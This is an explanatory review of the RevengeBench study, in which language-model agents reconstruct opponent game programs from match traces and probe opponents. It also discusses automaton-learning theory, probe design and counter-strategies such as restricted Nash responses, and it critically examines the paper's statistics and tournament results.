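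The standard error is about 3 points for the average over all five games and about 4 points for the difference between two models. The top four entries in mini-swe-agent lie within 4 points of each other, so their order could easily change in a second test. The gap between 72% and 34% is far too large to be luck, and the 11-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in Codex probably is too. In Halite alone, the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so GPT-5.4-mini's surprising lead over GPT-5 there, 73% to 61%, may be luck.

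Some of the variation comes from runs that failed completely. Of Gemma's 75 RoboCode runs, 14 ended early, and 5 of its Halite runs finished with a distance of at least 0.85, which is worse than the starter. Rahmani and colleagues kept these runs in the analysis because it is a real weakness if a model breaks its own program.

The noise also affects the finding that stronger targets are no harder to recover, which is based on a rank correlation of only 0.10 between a target's playing strength and its difficulty. All the targets come from the top 15 of 40 programs, so their strengths don't differ much. In RoboCode, the ratings imply that the strongest target would beat the weakest about 61% of the time, and even in RobotRumble, which has the widest range, the figure is about 73%. Difficulty is also hard to measure reliably. The same poker targets tended to be hard across the twelve models,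 with an intraclass correlation of 0.58, but the figure was 0.32 in BattleSnake and at most 0.20 in the other games. The narrow range of strengths and the unreliable difficulty measurements could hide a real link between the two. Still, the low correlation makes it unlikely that playing strength is the main obstacle to recovery among fairly good programs.

### Raw traces, summaries and one-shot guesses

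Rahmani and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones. In the "description-only" version, GPT-5.4-mini reads a sample of the mismatches after each round and writes a report on the rules the target seems to follow. The learner edits its program over five rounds using only these reports. It never sees the traces and can't write probes.

The fairest comparison is with learners that had the raw traces but no probes. GPT-5's average distance was 0.16 with traces and 0.17 with descriptions, not a meaningful difference. GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.23 with traces and 0.35 with descriptions. In BattleSnake, results were worse with descriptions for all four models, perhaps because a short report leaves out details such as how the target breaks ties.

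Halite was the exception. Descriptions gave a lower distance than traces for all four models, although for Gemma the difference was tiny.

| Model | Halite distance with traces | Halite distance with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.30 | 0.29 |

A Halite action can contain commands for a large number of cells, so the logs are long and a summary may make them easier for the learner to follow. Which model writes the summary may also matter. GPT-5.4-mini had the best Halite score of any model in mini-swe-agent, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek got the same distance as GPT-5.4-mini when they used its reports.

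Rahmani and colleagues call raw traces the strongest source of evidence. That holds for two of the four models, but GPT-5 did about equally well with traces and descriptions, and DeepSeek did better with descriptions. DeepSeek's average distance over four games was 0.20 with descriptions and 0.29 with traces. These averages exclude poker because DeepSeek submitted no valid poker program in the description-only version.

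The other baseline is the adapted version of ROTE. The learner observes one round of 20 matches and then writes five programs in separate sessions. Each session gets a different random sample of the traces and a different hint, such as to look for simple if-then rules or changes between modes of play. The software then submits the program that best fits all 20 matches.

GPT-5 got an average distance of 0.23 with five separate guesses, compared with 0.16 when it revised one program over five rounds without probes. GPT-5.4-mini got 0.28 with separate guesses and 0.23 with revision, although it did much better with separate guesses in RobotRumble. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B failed to produce valid code in the single round of editing allowed.

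These results favour revising a program over choosing among independent guesses, but the comparison isn't entirely even. A learner with five rounds also sees five times as many matches. Its score is the best of five measurements, so it benefits somewhat from luck, while the baseline submits a single program. GPT-5's lead of 0.07 is probably too large for luck alone to explain, but it's unclear how much of it comes from revision and how much from the extra matches.

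### Memory, scaffold and reasoning effort

Learners normally keep their conversation from one round to the next. When Rahmani and colleagues cleared it after each round, GPT-5's distance reduction fell from 71.9% to 67.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 49.9% to 46.6%, Grok-4.1-fast's from 47.2% to 46.1% and GPT-oss-120b's from 33.8% to 30.8%. None of these drops is clearly larger than the noise, but all four go in the same direction. The effect may be small because the learner's files were kept in both versions, so a model could leave notes for itself.

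A long conversation is expensive because the model reprocesses all of it at every step. The software therefore replaces older output with one-line summaries, which reduced costs by 11% to 22% in a test with GPT-5 on BattleSnake and Halite. The test showed no loss of accuracy, but six runs per setting were too few to rule out a fairly large one.

The scaffold and the reasoning effort made more difference. These are the average distances for GPT-5.5:

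| Game | mini-swe-agent, low effort | Codex, low effort | Codex, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Halite | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Poker | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| RoboCode | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| RobotRumble | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Rahmani and colleagues say that the two changes matter about equally. In the unrounded averages, though, switching to Codex lowers the distance by 0.024 and raising the effort lowers it by 0.044. More than half of the second improvement comes from Halite, where scores vary a lot between runs. More effort also didn't help consistently in mini-swe-agent. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than at low effort in BattleSnake but worse in poker and RoboCode, and it cost 70% more.

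The improvement from Codex suggests that mini-swe-agent holds at least some models back. Codex works only with OpenAI's models, so it isn't known how much the others would gain from a better scaffold. Yang and colleagues found little effect when they replaced mini-swe-agent with a scaffold that had more tools. In their test, models climbed a ranked list of human-written opponents, and the change moved three models by at most two ranks. But that test measured how well a model's program plays, and the scaffold may matter more for working out another program's rules.

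### How learners fail

Many learners run out of steps. DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6 hit the 30-step limit before submitting in about 70% of rounds. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and other moderately active learners did so in a little under 40%. One common cause is an analysis script that keeps failing on the same bug. For instance, GPT-oss-120b had a promising question about whether a BattleSnake target moves away from its opponents' heads, but spent the round's last steps on a script that kept failing with the same syntax error.

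Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4-mini issued few commands and almost never ran out of steps. Gemma used more of its commands to write code than to do anything else, and it rarely ran that code. Neither using few steps nor using many was clearly better. GPT-5 had the highest score with a moderate number of steps, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used nearly all of its steps and finished in the bottom half. Yang and colleagues likewise found no correlation in CodeClash between how much a model edits and how often it wins.

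Some programs crash during scoring. At least one submission failed in 44% of Grok-4.1-fast's runs and in 23% of GPT-oss-120b's. The other models' rates ranged from 0% to 8%, with most failures in Halite, where the learner has to write C.

The failure common to every model was making a good program worse in a later round, as described earlier. The strongest models did this least. In the fourth round of a BattleSnake run, GPT-5 traced one such setback to its own last edit, which had changed how the program chose among moves when its main rule didn't apply.

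A learner could avoid many of these setbacks by testing each new version on the traces it still has from all earlier rounds, and going back to the old version if the new one fits them less well. Models often skip this kind of check. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 20%.

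## Probe opponents as experiments

A learner that only watches matches depends on what the opponents happen to do. If none of them ever defects, it can't find out that the target is grim. A *probe opponent* is one that the learner writes to put the target in more informative situations. Under *passive access*, the learner sees only matches against opponents it didn't choose. Under *active access*, it can also play the target against its own probes.

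A probe gives the learner less control than a direct query, where the learner can choose any input and see the output. A BattleSnake learner can't put the target in a corner with a rival's head two squares away and ask for its next move. It has to write a snake that creates this position during a game, and the target's own moves or the random placement of food may prevent that. Rahmani and colleagues think this is closer to real science, because a biologist can't put an animal into an arbitrary internal state either, and can only act on it through its surroundings.

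In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a probe comes close to a direct query. The target's automaton takes only its opponent's moves as input, so a probe can feed it any sequence of moves. But the learner can't choose the target's initial internal state.

### A single defection

The simplest useful probe for the three players in the standing example cooperates in every round except round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
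|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D |

Round 3 separates "always cooperate" from the other two players, and round 4 separates tit for tat from grim.

Against grim, this experiment works only once per match, because after round 2 the target defects whatever the probe does. Repeating the test, for example to check whether the target made a mistake, requires starting a new match. RevengeBench allows this because its targets carry nothing over from one match to the next, but a new match wouldn't reset a person who holds a grudge.

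### Experiments on automata

The Moore machine is named after the mathematician Edward Moore, who in 1956 studied what an experimenter can learn about such a machine from its inputs and outputs. By his argument, if two machines with m and n internal states don't behave identically, some sequence of at most m + n − 2 inputs makes them act differently. Tit for tat and grim have two states each, so two inputs are enough, and "defect, cooperate" tells them apart.

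Moore also described a machine whose starting state no single run can identify, because every first input destroys information that another input would have revealed. He proved that after any experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further test. For example, after 999 rounds nobody can rule out a player that plays tit for tat for 1,000 rounds and then defects for ever. An experiment can identify a machine only if the experimenter knows an upper limit on its number of states or gets some other help.

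In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that the problem becomes tractable when a teacher answers two types of question. Her algorithm, L*, learns from the answers. In a *membership query*, the learner asks what the target does after a given sequence of inputs. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a sequence after which the proposed machine and the target act differently.

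"Tit for two tats" retaliates only after two defections in a row, so the single-defection probe cannot distinguish it from "always cooperate".

1. The learner asks for the target's move at the start, after C and after D. All three answers are C, so it proposes a machine with one state, "always cooperate".
2. The teacher rejects this machine and gives the counterexample D, D, after which the target defects.
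3. The learner adds the histories D and D, D to its table, together with every history that is one move longer. The target cooperates both at the start and after a single D. But one further defection leads to cooperation in one case and retaliation in the other, so these two histories must correspond to different internal states.
4. The learner adds a column for the target's move after one more defection, and fills in the gaps with further membership queries.

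| Opponent's moves so far | Target's next move | Target's move after one more defection |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | C | C |
| D | C | D |
| D, D | D | D |
| C | C | C |
| D, C | C | C |
| D, D, C | C | C |
| D, D, D | D | D |

The table contains three different pairs of answers, so the learner proposes a machine with three internal states. To find where a transition leads, it adds one move to a history and looks up the resulting pair. For example, adding cooperation to the history D, D gives the pair C, C, which identifies the starting state. The teacher accepts this machine. Learning takes eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. Because the target moves in every round, a single match answers several membership queries, and four short matches would cover all eleven.

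Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2021), in *Active Learning Sound Negotiations*, contrast active learning with passive learning from a fixed set of examples, which is computationally much harder. The number of queries L* needs is only polynomial in the size of the machine. Its weak point is equivalence queries, which nobody can answer if the target is a black box. Muscholl and Walukiewicz note that the learner then has to approximate them by testing. RevengeBench's list of mismatches can partly substitute for these queries, but it contains only the counterexamples that occurred in the recorded matches.

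L* also assumes that every query starts from the same state. In 1989 Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to learn without resets by using a *homing sequence*, a series of inputs chosen so that the machine's outputs reveal which state it ends up in. The learner plays the sequence and continues the experiment from that state. One cooperative move always returns tit for tat to its starting state. No sequence brings Pavlov to the same state from both of its states, but it cooperates in one and defects in the other, so its current move reveals which one it is in. The method can't reverse grim's permanent switch to defection, so once a probe has triggered it, the learner can only study the state in which grim defects.

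### Learning an opponent while playing it

Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, applied these ideas to opponents in repeated games. Their learner infers the opponent's automaton from the moves in the game, without a teacher, and then works out the best strategy against it.

A learner that always plays the best reply to its current model may never find out that the model is wrong. For example, if it believes it is facing grim, it will cooperate and never discover that the other player would have tolerated any number of defections. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) added deliberate exploration, which significantly improved the learner's results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) replaced the single model with a probability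 distribution over models, so that the learner values each move both for the points it should bring in the long run and for what it would reveal about the opponent. This did better than other ways of exploring in the paper's experiments.

Exploration can lose the learner many points, which matters if its score counts. In the earlier example of a 100-round match, defecting throughout instead of cooperating gains 200 points against "always cooperate" but loses 196 against grim. It therefore raises the expected score only if the learner gives "always cooperate" a probability of at least about one half. Waiting reduces the possible loss. Compared with steady cooperation, cooperating through round 98 and defecting in the last two rounds gains 4 points against "always cooperate" and loses nothing against grim. The opponent's move in round 100 then shows which player it is. This information comes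 too late for the current match but would help in the next one.

RevengeBench mostly removes this trade-off because points in probe matches don't count. The learner can write a probe that loses every match, as long as the target's moves are informative. But the number of probes is limited, and writing them and reading the results takes steps.

### The combination lock

No method of probing can identify every player efficiently. Imagine a player that cooperates for ever unless its opponent opens with one exact sequence of n moves, after which it defects for ever. Each match tests one opening. As with a combination lock, a wrong attempt reveals only that it was wrong, even if just the last move was incorrect. If A is the set of available moves, the search can take on the order of |A|ⁿ matches. For a ten-move sequence, that is 1,024 matches in the prisoner's dilemma and more than a million in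 a game where each move is one of four directions.

A learner in RevengeBench can write at most 25 probes per target, so if each probe tried one opening sequence, it would have a 2.4% chance of unlocking the ten-move lock in the prisoner's dilemma. L* would find the combination easily, but only because the teacher's counterexample to an equivalence query contains it. Random testing could not replace that query because it would almost never hit the right sequence.

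Programmers rarely have a reason to write an exact lock into a game-playing program. A branch that requires several rare conditions at once is more plausible and causes a milder version of the problem. If the target's behaviour changes a little with each condition, the learner may manage to meet them one at a time. If nothing changes until all of them hold, the learner still has to guess.

### Choosing a probe by expected disagreement

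When the learner has a few candidate programs that still fit the evidence, it can choose a probe by simulation. It runs each candidate against each possible probe and groups the candidates that would produce identical traces. If P(g) is the total probability of the candidates in group g, then

1 − Σ P(g)²

is the probability that two candidates, drawn independently according to their current probabilities, would behave differently. The best probe by this measure is the one with the highest value. A probe with a value of zero is useless for choosing among the candidates.

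This example assigns a probability of one fifth to each of the five policies from the first section that fit a trace of mutual cooperation and need at most two internal states. They are "always cooperate", tit for tat, grim, Pavlov, and "single punisher", which answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates whatever happened.

| Probe | Groups of candidates | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
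| Always cooperates | All five together | 0 |
| Always defects | {always cooperate}, {tit for tat, grim}, {single punisher, Pavlov} | 0.64 |
| Defects only in round 2 | {always cooperate}, {tit for tat, single punisher}, {grim, Pavlov} | 0.64 |
| Defects in rounds 2, 4 and 5 | Each on its own | 0.80 |

The probe with three defections identifies the policy by round 6 if the target never makes a mistake. If the target occasionally does, the learner should prefer probes that make the candidate policies differ in many rounds, so that a single mistaken move can't determine which policy the learner infers.

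*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same principle in program synthesis, where an algorithm chooses an input on which its candidate programs disagree and discards those that the answer contradicts. The method depends on which candidates are listed. For example, tit for two tats isn't among the five policies, and against the probe that defects only in round 2 it would produce the same trace as "always cooperate". The probe with three defections would at least show that the list is incomplete, because tit for two tats would cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth, which none of the five policies would do.

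A learner also needs at least two candidates for this to work. In RevengeBench, the learner keeps and revises a single program. Its notes or reasoning can still include rival explanations, as GPT-5's did for how a BattleSnake target breaks ties, but the procedure doesn't require them.

### What probes added in RevengeBench

Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probes, using the same number of ordinary matches and steps in both cases. The table shows how much lower the average action distance was with probes, calculated from the rounded results. A negative number means the model did worse with probes.

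| Model | BattleSnake | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The mean gain over the 20 model-game pairs was 0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.046. DeepSeek accounted for almost all of this gain, with a mean of 0.052. The other three models together gained about 0.001.

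In Rahmani and colleagues' results, probing did better in 12 of the 20 pairs and worse in 5, and the other 3 are tied after rounding. They count 16 improvements, but there would be only 15 even if all three ties were small improvements. They also write that probing doesn't hurt any model, which is roughly true of the averages but not of individual games. In BattleSnake, GPT-5.4-mini's distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32 with probing.

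Much of this variation could be chance, since each model attempted each target once with probes and once without. If the other models vary between runs as much as Gemma did, noise alone would give the 20 differences a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is what Rahmani and colleagues observed. The mean difference of 0.013 has a standard error of about 0.01, so it isn't clearly different from zero.

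DeepSeek's gain is more than twice its standard error of about 0.02, which makes it the best evidence that probes help. But part of the gain may not be due to the probes. Without probes, DeepSeek's poker distances averaged 0.12 across the 15 targets, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With probes, the average was 0.05 and the standard deviation was 0.06. A single program that failed completely, with a distance of 1, would explain nearly all of that difference. Without the poker result, DeepSeek's gain over the five games would fall to about 0.04.

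### Informative, empty and failed probes

The quality of the probes varied widely. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake probe that avoids walls and occupied squares, because a snake that survives longer puts the target in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted probes that stay still or do nothing. Such probes can be useful as controls, since they show what the target does when nobody interferes. But like an opponent that always cooperates, they never trigger the parts of the target's program that react to an active opponent.

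Other probes produced no data because their code was invalid, crashed or ran out of time. This almost never happened with GPT-5.5 and happened most often with Grok-4.1-fast and Gemma 4 31B. The failures were concentrated in Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble. A failed probe still uses up steps that the learner could have spent on the traces it already had. Rahmani and colleagues give this as the reason some models did worse with probes.

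But it can't be the only factor, because DeepSeek gained the most from probing even though it was among the models with the most failed probes in RoboCode. Models used most of their probes in the early rounds and later turned to editing their code. Probing early makes sense for finding a first hypothesis, but a learner with a nearly correct program could also use a late probe to choose between two specific explanations of its remaining errors.

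### Exploring by playing

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested a more direct form of probing. Their benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 hidden systems of six types, including ciphers, circuits and opponents in repeated games. In the game task, the language model plays an exploratory game of 8 to 15 rounds itself instead of writing a probe program, and chooses each move after seeing the previous round. It then plays the same opponent again for points. Its score is the share it earns of the points an optimal strategy would have earned, so it needs to exploit the opponent but doesn't have to write down the opponent's program.

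| Opponents | People, one exploratory game | Best model, one game | People, two games | Best model, two games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 79% | 98% | 83% |
| Hard | 65% | 35% | 100% | 52% |

The easy opponents follow a fixed strategy, such as repeating a seven-move cycle in rock-paper-scissors, while the hard ones adapt to the game. People gained more from the second game than the best model did, although they played only four of the hard opponents. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed a lot since.

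Yin and colleagues also tested whether models adapt their experiments to what they find. In the circuit and cipher tasks, they gave three models the answer to each query immediately or withheld all the answers until the end. The models scored about the same either way, which suggests that they weren't using early answers to plan later queries. In a circuit with eight inputs, OpenAI's o4-mini almost always switched on one input at a time. Yin and colleagues call this inefficient, but their own theoretical analysis recommends nearly the same procedure for simple circuits. The model's mistake was not moving on to combinations of inputs when the circuit required them.

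Their analysis also gives the minimum number of queries for each task, but the figures for games conflict with the classical results. For an opponent that repeats a cycle of P moves, the analysis gives a minimum of P + 1 rounds. P rounds are enough if the learner knows P, and even P + 1 can be too few if it doesn't, because "rock, paper, scissors, rock" fits both a cycle of three and a cycle of four.

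Yin and colleagues say that, for an opponent that is an automaton with S states, the number of membership queries grows in proportion to S × |A|. But Angluin's polynomial result requires equivalence queries as well. With membership queries alone, ruling out every combination of the ten-move combination lock in the prisoner's dilemma takes 1,024 tries, even though the lock has only 12 states and 2 actions. The bound also conflicts with Yin and colleagues' own rule that the answers must carry enough information to tell all the candidates apart. The number of different automata with S states grows so quickly that, for a fixed set of actions, the learner needs on the order of S log S single-move answers, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of S.

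The error affects how we interpret the scores. Yin and colleagues list one exploratory game as the theoretical minimum even for a hard opponent, and conclude that models fail because they explore badly, not because they have too few turns. One game may include enough moves to identify some opponents, but the analysis doesn't establish this for the hard ones. People improved from 65% to 100% after a second game, which suggests that one game was often not enough.

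### Direct queries to a circuit

In *ChiProgramBench*, Gou and colleagues give coding agents much more control than a probe opponent allows. The target is a digital circuit, such as a processor core or an image decoder. An agent can send it any sequence of inputs, read the outputs on each clock cycle and reset it at any time. The hidden tests use only input sequences that the agent could have tried during its experiments. The agent then has to build a replacement from basic logic gates.

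Only 15.7% of 648 attempts passed every test, even though the six models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Telling the agents what the circuit was for and what each pin did left this share unchanged. The task is harder than RevengeBench in other ways, since a replacement has to produce every output on exactly the right cycle, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Still, the result shows that even with unlimited access to the target's inputs, an agent has to think of the informative sequence. For example, a rebuilt image decoder may handle an uninterrupted stream but fail if a reset arrives halfway through.

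### Why the measured gain is small

RevengeBench's gain from probes may be small because the learner already sees 100 matches against varied opponents. Rahmani and colleagues stress how much models recover from those matches alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a probe is valuable because the trace contains no defections. Matches against a pool of 39 competent programs are unlikely to leave such a large gap in the trace.

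Another explanation is that the learners lacked skill, which fits the empty and failed probes. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for agents that rebuild web games after exploring them by clicking and typing. Among the weaker models, most of the attributable failures arose during exploration, before the agent had written any code. But lack of skill doesn't explain GPT-5's result. It designed sensible experiments and still gained only 0.013 on average, with no measurable gain in poker or RoboCode.

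The scoring also limits how much a probe can help, because the test matches use the same pool of ordinary opponents that the learner watches. A probe may reveal how the target treats a very unusual opponent, but this improves the score only if an ordinary opponent leads to a similar situation. A learner that discovers grim's second state gets no credit if everyone in the test cooperates, although the discovery would matter to someone who planned to defect. The targets are fixed programs that don't react to being tested, which makes probing easier than it might be in other settings.

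For GPT-5, the rich traces and the choice of test opponents seem the most likely reasons. For GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma, poor probes probably matter too, though the noise is too large to say how much. Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give every learner the traces from expert-written probes. If the reconstructions improved, the learners' own probes were the problem. Researchers could also score the existing reconstructions against unusual opponents that neither group of learners had met. If the active learners' reconstructions did clearly better, their probes had helped in ways the ordinary test matches didn't measure.

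## Using a recovered program to play against its owner

A player with a runnable copy of its opponent can simulate as many matches as it likes in private, search for the strategy that scores highest against the copy, and then play that strategy against the real opponent. Game theorists call the highest-scoring strategy a *best response*. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last one.

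### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A model predicts the opponent's next move correctly with probability p, and its errors fall evenly on the other two moves. If the model predicts rock, the user plays paper. The user wins if the prediction was right, ties if the opponent plays paper, and loses if the opponent plays scissors. The average score per round is

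p − (1 − p)/2 = (3p − 1)/2.

An accuracy of 80% therefore earns 0.7 points per round, or about 700 points in a match of 1,000 rounds. Guessing gives p = 1/3, which earns nothing.

The user's earnings also depend on which errors the model makes. If the opponent always plays paper when the model wrongly predicts rock, each error results in a tie, and the user earns 0.8 per round at the same accuracy. If the opponent always plays scissors instead, the user loses those rounds and earns 0.6.

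A model that gives probabilities for the opponent's next move can do better than one that names a single move. If an opponent plays rock half the time and scissors half the time, the best response is rock, which ties with rock and beats scissors. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, rock averages 0.5 per round. A user whose model predicted only rock might play paper, which would win and lose equally often and average 0.

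### An opponent that knows it is being modelled

A common way to model an opponent is to count how often it has made each move. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) points out that this implicitly assumes the opponent draws each move independently. An opponent that knows the player's method can exploit that assumption. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the player always plays the best response to the counts so far, and plays paper when all three moves look equally good. The opponent can do the same calculation and play whatever beats the result.

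| Round | Opponent's earlier moves | User's best response | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | 1 scissors | Rock | Paper |
| 3 | 1 scissors, 1 paper | Scissors | Rock |

After round 3 the counts are equal again and the cycle repeats, so the user loses every round. Yet the counts match those of a harmless opponent that plays each move a third of the time. A model that tracked sequences would detect this cycle. But if a fixed rule determines the user's moves from the history, an opponent that knows the rule can always compute the next move and beat it.

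An opponent can also set a trap without knowing the user's exact rule. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a player that first plays in one style to mislead the model and then exploits the user's response.

Even without deception, a best response can fail badly if the model is slightly wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested this in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs from about five million hands each and computed an approximate best response to each model. They got the best models by having each program play a trivial opponent that called and raised with equal probability, because this led the program into a wide range of situations.

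Each response beat the program it was designed for, often by a large margin, but usually lost to the other programs. One of the seven programs, A60, was so weak that the best response to it won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand, almost three times what a player loses by always folding. Yet the responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. An approximate equilibrium strategy, which doesn't depend on the opponent, lost to none of the seven but won only 93 thousandths per hand against A60.

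### Restricted Nash responses

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability one third. Its average score is zero against any opponent, so it is safe, but it can't take advantage of an opponent that plays rock too often. The *exploitability* of a strategy is the most an opponent can make it lose on average, compared with equilibrium play. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can always play scissors.

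Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the *restricted Nash response*. The user solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability q and otherwise plays freely. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this free play as rational and informed by knowledge of the user's beliefs. The solution is the ordinary equilibrium strategy when q is 0 and the full best response when q is 1.

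If the model predicts that an opponent will play rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, the solution for any q between about 0.42 and 0.74 is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This table compares that strategy with the alternatives.

| User's strategy | Average score if the model is right | Worst average score |
|---|---|---|
| Each move with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
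| Best response with probability 1/3, equilibrium with probability 2/3 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Restricted response: paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Best response: always paper | 0.70 | −1 |

The restricted response keeps two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. The second row shows a simpler hedge, which *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) uses as one of its methods. It mixes the best response with equilibrium play, so the gain and the risk shrink in proportion. At the same risk, it gains half as much here as the restricted response because it still sometimes plays scissors, which loses to rock.

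Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted response is the best reply to the model among all strategies with the same limit on exploitability. In their poker tests, giving up a little of the winnings against the model greatly reduced the risk. The method was designed for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to games with more players or partly shared interests, which would include the prisoner's dilemma.

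The user still has to choose q, and a bad choice can lead to large losses. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead lets the user set a maximum acceptable loss. Its program counts the opponent's actions and waits for strong statistical evidence that some frequency differs from equilibrium play. It then builds a cautious model, computes restricted responses at several values of q, and calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against each one. It only plays a response whose exploitability is within the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the limit.

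They tested this in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck. Against one opponent with many slight weaknesses, a restricted response with q at 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The full method kept every strategy's exploitability within the limit of 0.15 chips per hand, while a simple mix based on the same estimates reached 2.04. The guarantee covers the average loss, so a player can still lose more in an unlucky run of cards. It also depends on calculating the worst case exactly, which is feasible only in fairly small games. A player of Halite or BattleSnake would have to estimate the worst case by testing against many opponents, and could miss the most damaging one.

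### RevengeBench's tournament

The targets in RevengeBench are fixed programs that can't set traps, so a counter-strategy only has to cope with errors in the reconstruction. Rahmani and colleagues ran a tournament to find out whether the reconstructions were good enough to help. A language model, the challenger, wrote a program to beat one target. It had five rounds, each with 30 games, and could revise its program after seeing the results. There were three conditions:

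- *Blind*: the challenger knew only the rules of the game.
- *Recovered*: it also got the best reconstruction from the main experiment.
- *Oracle*: it got the target's true source code instead.

The challengers were GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast. They played against 20 targets, five in each of the four games other than poker.

All five challengers won most often with the true source, less often with recovered code, and least often blind, so even an imperfect reconstruction was useful. In RoboCode the comparison is slightly confounded because the true source was in Java and the recovered code was in Python.

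How much the code helped depended on the challenger. GPT-5's results were almost the same in all three conditions, because it already won often when blind. The weaker models beat more targets, and by wider margins, when they had code to read. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini did gain a lot from the true source in round 1, but the gain shrank towards zero as their blind versions learned from the results of earlier games, so the code mainly saved them a few rounds of trial and error. DeepSeek and Grok kept their advantage through all five rounds, because their blind versions barely improved.

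Rahmani and colleagues also report how each model's gain from the code correlated with its blind win rate.

| Challenger | Correlation with true source | Correlation with recovered code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.41 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.74 | −0.55 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −0.81 | −0.53 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.66 | −0.66 |

They take these correlations as confirmation that weaker models benefit more. But each correlation is calculated across the 20 targets for a single model, so it shows only that the model gains more against targets it struggles with. The evidence about weaker models comes from comparing the challengers' win rates.

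Part of the correlation is also built into the calculation. The gain is the informed win rate minus the blind one, so a blind run that goes badly by chance lowers the blind win rate and raises the gain. If the two win rates were equally variable and uncorrelated, the correlation between the blind win rate and the gain would be −0.71. The win rates are surely related, since a tough target is tough in every condition, so the artefact is probably smaller. Still, the correlations in the table are weak evidence on their own. The gain is also capped, since a challenger that wins 90% of its games blind can't gain more than 10 points.

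A larger uncertainty is why the code helped. All the targets were among the best programs in their pool, so a challenger that received a target's code also saw an example of how to play the game well. A weak model might have improved just as much with the code of some other strong program. The tournament didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing the opponent and how much came from seeing a strong program.

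The choice of targets makes the recovered code look more useful than it usually would be. Rahmani and colleagues used the five targets per game that the learners had recovered most accurately, because they considered poor reconstructions uninformative. That is reasonable for testing whether a good reconstruction helps, but the result doesn't show how much a typical one would help.

On the other hand, the prompt may have limited the challengers' gains. It warned them against fragile exploits and told them to write a robust program first, then refine it using insights from the opponent's code. It didn't suggest running that code to search for a best response. A challenger that did this systematically might have gained much more, especially with the true source.

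The size of the tournament is unclear too. The main text gives 540 runs and the appendix gives 720. Five models, three conditions, 20 targets and three repetitions would make 900. Both the main text and the appendix give a total of about 81,000 games, which matches 540 runs of 150 games each. Some combinations were probably never run, but the paper doesn't identify them.

### Writing the best response as code

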